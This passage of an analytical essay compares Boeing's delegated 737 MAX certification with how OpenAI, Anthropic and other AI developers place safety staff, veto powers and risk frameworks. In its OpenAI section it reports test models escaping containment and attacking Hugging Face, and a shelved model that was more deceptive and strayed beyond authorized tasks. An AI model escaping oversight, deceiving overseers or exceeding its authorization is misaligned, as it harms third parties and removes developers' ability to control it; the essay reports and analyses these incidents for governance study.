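| Pay | From their employer, or from clients if they were consultants | From Boeing |
| Supervision of delegated work | A named contact at the FAA | Boeing managers, with the FAA overseeing the unit as a whole |
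| Contact with the FAA | Regular and direct | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |

Company engineers had a conflict of interest under both versions of delegated authority because their employer paid them, but under the older version they owed their position to the FAA. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

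The FAA had a practical reason for the change, since its specialists were getting many inquiries from individual representatives and Boeing's managers and advisers could filter them. This saved the FAA time, but the FAA also heard less. A team of US and foreign aviation authorities later found that Boeing's representatives could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented way of meeting a rule, so an engineer worried about a design had to go through Boeing.

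By 2015, the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing and had found that some employees who should have represented the FAA were representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million to settle the cases and agreed that the two people in charge of its delegated work would not advocate for Boeing. The settlement took effect in January 2016, more than a year before the FAA approved the MAX.

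### What Boeing's engineers knew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157.

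The FAA at first kept approval of the main safety documents for MCAS, but later delegated it to Boeing. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's own representatives were therefore best placed to question MCAS, and some did.

In 2013 Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead the FAA to examine it more closely and require more pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a representative approved this. Boeing's lawyers later replied that the team had kept the name MCAS. The House committee pointed out that, according to the same record, the name was for internal use.

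In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to make it more powerful, but did not update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. That June a test pilot had trouble controlling an aircraft because MCAS kept activating, and a representative asked whether other pilots could counteract it. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded there was "No real requirement violation". Another representative asked how MCAS would respond to false readings from the sensor, and colleagues largely dismissed the question. The pilots in both crashes faced false sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation.

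Several representatives also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". This should have made Boeing reconsider how quickly it expected pilots to react. No rule required the representatives to tell the FAA, and none of them did.

In 2017 another representative learned that a warning light did not work on most MAX aircraft. The light was meant to show when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. Boeing did not class it as critical to safety, but the approved design included it. Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or its customers about the fault.

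Boeing's engineers noticed the right dangers but raised them with colleagues who were trying to get the aircraft approved. A direct route to the FAA would probably have helped most in June 2016, when a representative was already asking the right question and needed someone outside Boeing to consider it. It might have helped less with the simulator result, because the engineers who knew about it did not think they had to report it.

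The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its test pilots learned about the redesign by taking part in the test flights, but they did not tell other FAA offices. At about the time of the redesign, the office responsible for pilot training let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. That office did not learn that the system had become more powerful until after the Lion Air crash.

### Pressure at Boeing and at the FAA

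In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The MAX's chief engineer and its program manager told the committee they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

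The survey shows that many representatives felt uneasy, but not how often pressure changed a decision. It leaves out those who did not respond, and its figures cover Boeing's representatives in general, not just those working on the MAX. The committee also overstated the result when it wrote in its list of findings that the 39 percent had "experienced" undue pressure.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. If they are right, an engineer who checked only for compliance could approve a dangerous design.

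Government engineers face pressure too. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the division that certifies aircraft said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so the most dissatisfied may be overrepresented. But the committee also found cases in which senior FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists, including one about the MAX's rudder cables and one about lightning protection on the 787, a larger Boeing airliner.

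### The case for delegation

The FAA could not have done all of this work itself. In 2019 its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. It assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programs, and some of these staff were new to the work. Boeing's engineers also know their aircraft far better than any outsider could. Aviation regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers for the same reasons.

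Delegation can also help a regulator concentrate on the greatest dangers. Company-wide delegation was supposed to let manufacturers approve familiar, low-risk designs while the FAA examined anything new or critical to safety. MCAS was both new and critical to safety, so defenders of delegation can argue that the FAA handed over the wrong task, which does not show that delegation itself is a mistake.

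They can also point to the safety record. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per passenger in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. Between 2010 and 2018 only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

This record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it is weak evidence for letting companies appoint and manage the representatives. The company-wide version was not fully in place until 2009, about halfway through those 20 years. In 2018 airlines still flew many aircraft that the FAA had approved under the older version. The US figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because they happened to foreign airlines abroad.

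Unions representing FAA staff had made a narrower criticism in February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX. The FAA planned to involve its engineers less in certification and rely more on audits afterward, which the unions warned would probably miss unsafe designs. They also said that expecting a company with a lot of money at stake to always judge itself correctly "contradicts human nature". Their criticism is compatible with delegating most of the work, as long as the FAA's own engineers examine the riskiest parts before approval.

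### What Boeing and Congress changed

Boeing reorganized after the second crash. Its engineers had reported to the heads of the businesses that built and sold the aircraft, but from 2019 they all reported to the company's chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. Boeing also created a central product safety organization, which reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. The chief engineer therefore oversaw both the people who designed aircraft and the people who checked their safety, but the safety organization could also go to the board.

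In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept company-wide delegation but restored parts of the older system. Boeing still paid the representatives, but the FAA now had to approve new ones at companies that design aircraft and assign its own advisers to communicate with them. The law also made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with representatives' delegated work, and it led to a rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems.

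Congress also ordered an independent review of companies with this authority. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, focuses on Boeing. Over a year, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, studied seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees.

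| What Boeing changed | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Made all engineers report up to the chief engineer (2019) | The chief pilot had no comparable authority, and pilots' views did not consistently reach top decision-makers |
| Set up a board safety committee, which advises on executives' pay (2019) | Product safety made up about 4 percent of the 2022 annual bonus |
| Opened a confidential online channel for safety concerns (2019) | Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers |
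| Separated the management of delegated work from design teams and business units (2021) | Some representatives hardly dealt with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Appointed an ombudsperson to advise representatives (2022) | Representatives still described retaliation or feared it |

The expert panel concluded that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. Managers could still punish representatives by influencing their salaries or furlough ranking. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or changed their assignments. Supervisors who influenced a representative's pay and career also helped assess how well that person did the FAA's work. Dual reporting leaves safety staff exposed to retaliation when delivery managers still control their pay.

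The panel also found that managers might have to investigate safety reports from within their own reporting chain. When the panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the reforms to delegated work were effective, Boeing did not provide any.

The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not publish a count, so these findings do not show how common retaliation was. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The briefings would more likely have made them cautious than critical, so the complaints deserve some weight.

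The panel also found that Boeing's human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment, had lost influence as the company cut jobs, moved its headquarters and dispersed its expertise. They had once been a respected group working closely together in the Seattle area, and a new reporting line could not quickly restore that. They could have been especially useful in judging how pilots would react to MCAS. Boeing told the panel it was rebuilding the group.

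The House committee wanted representatives to tell the FAA more about their concerns. The panel, however, told the FAA not to pressure representatives for information outside their delegated work, after learning that FAA staff sometimes asked them about matters such as Boeing's control of its suppliers. Both aims are reasonable. Representatives should be free to report any danger, but colleagues who see them as the FAA's informants may stop telling them things. Some employees were already reluctant to discuss compliance with representatives, partly because arguing with them could look like interference.

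The panel also heard that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's representatives, without consulting either. An engineer who risks her career by refusing an approval achieves little if her employer can get it from someone more senior at the regulator. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, including seven addressed to it alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

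### The door plug

AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* notes that the panel's review was already under way when an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost its door plug in flight on January 5, 2024. Nobody died when the plug, which fills the space for an unused emergency exit, came off.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, published its final report in 2025. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so others could repair damaged rivets nearby. They closed it without putting back the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nobody inspected the plug afterward. The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also blamed the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of removed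 parts.

Boeing's most important structural reforms after 2019 concerned its engineers, but this failure happened among the people who assembled the aircraft. In June 2018 Edward Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's Renton factory, had warned the head of the 737 program that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were bypassing established procedures. He recommended temporarily stopping the production line. Pierson later testified that he said the military would stop in such circumstances, and that the program head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production.

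Pierson warned about assembly problems, so acting on his warning would not have corrected MCAS. But he described the kind of breakdown that later left the bolts out. Although he was a senior member of the delivery line, he could not stop production without the program head's agreement.

Taking authority away from Boeing did not prevent the accident either. Since 2019 the FAA itself had issued the certificate that clears each new MAX to fly, so its inspectors had approved this aircraft. The cabin wall would have hidden the missing bolts during a final inspection.

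### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

The FAA took back only part of Boeing's delegated authority after the crashes. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's representatives continued to do other work for the FAA, including on new designs, and in 2025 the FAA renewed the company's overall authorization for three years.

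In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all its new MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The decision followed an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*).

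The FAA said its inspectors and Boeing's had produced similar findings. This is useful evidence that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's at the final check, at least while the FAA was comparing the results. It is weaker evidence about defects that neither group could see by then. The FAA plans to use the time it saves to look for defects earlier in production, when an inspector could still see whether a door plug has its bolts. Funk reports that the FAA has also raised the production limit it imposed after the door-plug accident, from 38 MAX aircraft a month to 47.

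The certificates would not have exposed the fault in MCAS, because both aircraft that crashed had the software specified in the approved design. Catching a fault like that depends on the engineers who assess designs. The FAA approved the design of the largest MAX, the 737 MAX 10, on October 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). Boeing's representatives now have better legal protection and an FAA adviser they can talk to, but Boeing still sets their pay.

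## OpenAI: safety teams moved into research and product development

After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing made its engineers report to a chief engineer instead of to the businesses that sold its aircraft. OpenAI has moved its safety staff closer to the people who develop its products. Between May 2024 and February 2026 it closed three teams that worked on long-term questions about AI. In July 2026 it put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research.

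OpenAI argues that safety staff can influence a model more if they work on it from the start. Critics reply that people who answer to research leaders have less power to delay or block those leaders' work. In the months after the merger, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and shelved a model that had fallen short in safety tests. Safety concerns could therefore still stop work at the company, but it is harder to tell how much the safety staff influenced either decision.

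### From separate teams to one research organization

In 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

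OpenAI moved the team's researchers into its main research organization. Several AI safety experts told The Information at the time that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, partly because it could create conflict between the two groups of researchers.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the wider world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Brundage wrote that his research would be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026). His reason for leaving doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the team instead of finding it another leader.

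A month earlier OpenAI had set up a Mission Alignment team to promote its stated mission of making sure AGI benefits everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the change, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026).

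These three teams did research, gave advice or promoted the mission, and approving releases was not their main job. The July 2026 merger mattered more for daily decisions because it affected the staff who test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Johannes Heidecke, who had led this work as head of safety systems since 2024, told colleagues that month that he was leaving.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the merger to staff in a memo seen by Zeff, who reported the merger for Wired. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment (the work of making models behave as people intend) and became vice president of research and safety. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, who reports to Chen.

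Safety may have been part of research before the July merger. In the spring, Chen took charge of safety and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took charge of security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, which cites The Information. If that is right, the merger put one more executive, responsible for both safety and research, between the head of safety and Chen, but it did not end the independence of a separate safety office.

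### Chen's argument from speed

Chen justified the merger in his memo by writing that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them after much shorter cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Wired that safety staff should be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

Suppose OpenAI once took six months to prepare a model and now takes six weeks. A two-week safety review at the end would take up a third of the new schedule, compared with less than a tenth of the old one. Managers would be tempted to shorten the review, and a serious fault found in the last week would leave time only for a patch. Safety staff who had worked on the model since the first week could have found the fault early enough for the researchers to change the training.

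The same speed is also a reason for independence. After the loss of Columbia, Woods warned that a safety organization inside the chain of command is weakest when schedules are tightest. A safety engineer under Chen can join the discussion earlier, but her managers are also responsible for producing the next model quickly. Chen's argument is a good reason to put safety specialists in research teams, but not to have research leadership manage the head of safety. Specialists can work with a team every day while a separate office decides their pay and promotion.

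### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI also had a Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and added the company's reply on August 18.

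The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that the company has assigned different risks to different senior people. The Financial Times said that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

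OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article. She had written that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer suggests that Jain does, but three leaders reporting to one executive is not the same as one team working together.

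The difference could matter if a model were slightly better than expected at finding software flaws, planning laboratory work and improving its own code. Each leader could reasonably accept the change in their own field, while someone who saw all three results might want more tests. BP had also divided process safety among several functions before the Texas City explosion. OpenAI has avoided part of that problem by having all three leaders report to one person.

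The position of the head of preparedness is less clear. OpenAI hired one in early 2026, and Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the post still existed. But the statement that Constantin quotes does not mention the post.

### Who can stop a release

The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main published policy on severe risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. Under this policy, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards while it is still in development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

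The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the decisions, so it is the risk owner.

OpenAI created the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors, together half of the eight-person board, according to The Information. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that several senior employees, including the chief scientist, also belonged to it. Altman was therefore helping to oversee decisions for which he was responsible.

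After a 90-day review, the committee recommended independent governance for safety and security, and OpenAI adopted the recommendation that September. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee became a board oversight body with authority to delay launches. The committee is outside the delivery line, but its directors can delay a launch only if they learn of a problem in time and understand it.

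Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the nonprofit board and this committee in September 2026. His appointment makes the committee better able to test technical claims itself. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, calling these figures subjective beliefs, not the results of a model.

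In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Under the new document, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It records why it considers each model's remaining risk acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Major changes to the document go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

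OpenAI's document is supposed to satisfy the European Commission's code, which bars the executive who supports and monitors risk management from also running research or product development. The document does not name that executive. After the July merger, Glaese would be an awkward choice because she is responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI could comply by giving the job to someone outside research, such as its chief compliance officer.

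### Who can stop a training run

A model can be dangerous before anyone decides to release it, and the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold covers that risk. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. A final check before release would have come too late to prevent the escape or the attack.

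On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

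According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training team explains how it will discourage bad behavior, contain the model and monitor it. Another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. For the Nimrod aircraft, by contrast, nobody clearly had the job of looking for reasons to reject the safety case.

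Senior leaders review the result, and each can veto the run. They include the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The table compares this review process with the one for a release.

| | Releasing a model | Running frontier reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Preparedness Framework | September 2026 guidelines |
| Internal challenge | Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group | A dissent report, then review by senior leaders |
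| Who can stop it | The company's leadership, or the board committee by delaying the launch | Any one of the senior reviewers |
| Automatic stop | None in the general rules for release | The run pauses if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time |

Formally, then, the head of safety has more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. But Jain could have to veto a run that her own manager wants, and like some of Boeing's representatives, she might fear retaliation for refusing. An automatic pause relies less on individual courage, though people still have to decide which alerts count as high priority and how long staff have to respond.

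Under the guidelines, the senior research leaders in charge of a run remain responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. The effect will depend on how much weight the reviews give to safety. The bonus plan at the Texas City refinery gave safety much less weight than cost.

The guidelines also give the Safety and Security Committee access to the safety cases, and auditors enough access to check them. If someone discovers a problem that undermines a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every affected run. The company was still putting these measures into practice when it published them, and IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that it expected to revise them.

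### Resignations and critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there, only about 16 remained that August. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated more on products, and did not describe an organized protest.

In the summer of 2026 Heidecke, Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left or announced that they were leaving. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Several business executives left at about the same time, as OpenAI prepared to go public. One of Axios's sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, although someone who supported the changes would probably describe them that way.

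Resignations are mixed evidence about the structure. Leike blamed the company's priorities, and Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in its leaders. But Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, left to help found another AI company, and Brundage thought he could do more useful research elsewhere. People who are satisfied with their influence also have less reason to talk to reporters.

The turnover could weaken safety work whatever its cause. Safety systems has had three leaders since 2024 (Weng, Heidecke and Jain), while the director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years. A new head of safety has to learn which test results to doubt and which research leaders tend to play down bad news, possibly during a release.

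According to The Next Web, critics of the merger think a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. The experience of NASA and Boeing supports this concern. But the escape of July 2026 came too close to the merger to be good evidence that the new reporting lines had failed. It is better evidence about the containment OpenAI had built under the earlier arrangement.

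The incident also exposed uncertainty about OpenAI's risk thresholds. The company was treating GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, as High risk for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the models' behavior did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how that threshold worked. A rule that requires stronger safeguards above a threshold has little effect if the company can interpret the threshold narrowly.

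### The paused run and the shelved model

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model called Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent.

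In late September OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest model, after more reports of AI agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. On October 23 it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes stronger containment and the return to frontier training. The company later said it had lost ground to competitors by pausing both training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

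These pauses show that OpenAI was willing to give up time and computing power for safety. They are weaker evidence that its safety staff were influential, because its models had just attacked another company, which gave lawyers, directors and research leaders their own reasons to want a pause. NASA also stopped flying the Shuttle after each disaster, even though its safety staff had been almost silent beforehand.

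The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it followed internal tests of a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the model. Jain said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month OpenAI also published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes alignment tests among the safeguards for models that the company uses internally.

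OpenAI stopped the release after the merger, when Jain reported to a research executive, so the new structure did not prevent it from doing so. The structure may even have helped, if safety staff working closely with researchers designed better tests or persuaded them sooner that the results were serious. But the decision came soon after a public failure, when almost everyone at the company had reason to be careful. A harder test would come if the head of safety opposed a release a year after the last incident, when a competitor was about to launch a similar model.

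### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's public documents describe who may object to a training run or release, but not how often anyone has. Outsiders cannot see how many times the Safety Advisory Group has recommended against a release, or how often the leadership has overruled it. They also cannot see whether a senior reviewer has vetoed a training run under the September guidelines, or whether the board committee has ever delayed a launch that executives wanted. The published reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra do not show whether Jain persuaded the research leaders or they had already reached the same view.

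The documents also don't explain who decides the pay and promotion of safety staff at each level, or what happens to people who object. A survey like Boeing's could reveal whether safety staff feel pressure, but Boeing's results became public only through a whistleblower.

The September guidelines would make some of this easier to check. OpenAI says developers should publish the findings of investigations into serious misbehavior by models, and that employees should be able to request the original records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report, and two independent research firms published their own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

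Christiano wants the public to judge OpenAI and other developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can partly verify that a developer paused a run or shelved a model, because they can see that the model was not released. The public cannot see when a safety engineer drops a concern after talking to her manager, though the resident outside assessors that OpenAI agreed to admit in November 2026 may be close enough to hear about it.

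## Safety officers, audits and outside assessors at other AI developers

OpenAI's head of safety reports to an executive who is also responsible for research. Anthropic relies on a designated safety officer and on two bodies above its chief executive, but the officer normally makes the main decisions jointly with the chief executive, and the two bodies usually find out afterward. In late 2026 both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them, which gives the public an indirect view of decisions it could not see before.

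### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out who decides whether the catastrophic risks of its models are acceptable. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

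After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created the Trust to elect a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Requiring their approval here is sensible because a company worried about falling behind will find this argument tempting.

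The officer approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and interprets it when its meaning is unclear. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. The policy does not require the officer to be independent of research, and it does not specify who can dismiss the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

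Other employees provide some of the missing scrutiny. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one director must receive any breach report about the officer.

About once a year, Anthropic also hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed its main procedures. This can catch lapses like those Anthropic (2026) lists from the policy's first year, such as finishing some evaluations three days late. But like most audits of the Nimrod team, the review checks procedure, not whether the decisions were right.

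Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, came to see the rewrite fairly favorably, because they preferred honesty about competitive pressure to a promise the company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic set its own goals and judged its own progress, and they suggested requiring board approval to deploy models above a certain capability level. Anthropic has not adopted this requirement, but in April it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

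According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. So Anthropic was willing to stop releases even after dropping the earlier language. But under its policy, the chief executive and the officer would normally also decide when to resume.

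### Meta and Microsoft made opposite cuts

In November 2023 Meta broke up its company-wide Responsible AI team. It moved most of the staff into the group that built generative AI products and others into AI infrastructure. This put them closer to the products but left Meta without a separate team to question product decisions.

Microsoft had made the opposite cut that March, when it laid off the last members of its ethics and society team. Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Its members had worked with product designers to put Microsoft's responsible AI principles into practice. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, a central body that writes rules and reviews sensitive uses, but had fewer people who could show designers how to apply those rules.

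By 2025 Meta and Microsoft had both published frameworks for severe risks. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance made the decision, subject to internal audit and board oversight.

Google DeepMind's framework that year required a corporate governance body to accept a safety case before the general release of any model that had reached a danger threshold. xAI said it intended to name people responsible for particular risks. These frameworks show roughly who decides, but not whether those people also have a launch date to meet.

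### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria, which it adapts from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54 percent.

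| Governance question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the company have a dedicated executive risk officer? | Median of 0 percent. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 percent |
| Does internal audit play a part? | Seven of the 12 scored 0 percent |
| Does a board committee oversee risk? | Only two described one well |
| How did companies do on governance overall? | Median of 20 percent, against 75 percent for the best practices combined |

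The gap between typical and best practice was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. The low governance scores are harder to excuse because companies can copy governance from banks or nuclear operators, whereas they still have to invent some of the methods for measuring what an AI model might do. Stelling and colleagues also found that many companies said only that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

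The study's main weakness is that it scores documents rather than practice. A company could appoint an excellent risk officer without describing the job, or describe the job well and ignore the officer. US Naval Reactors, which has no separate safety department with a veto, might score badly on some of these criteria despite its safety record. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's merger of safety and research, so they are a poor guide to how the companies compare now.

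### What the law asks

The European Commission's code is the most specific about where safety staff should sit in a company, because it bars the executive who monitors severe risks from also running research or product development. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this rule. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

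The rule would make it hard for a chief science officer who runs research to do the monitoring job. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it could give that job to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. The law does not require an independent safety officer or give anyone a veto.

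A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to make vague commitments, because breaking a promise to consider a safety officer's advice is much harder to prove than breaking a promise to give the officer a veto.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Like that law, it relies mainly on developers to describe their own arrangements and then follow them.

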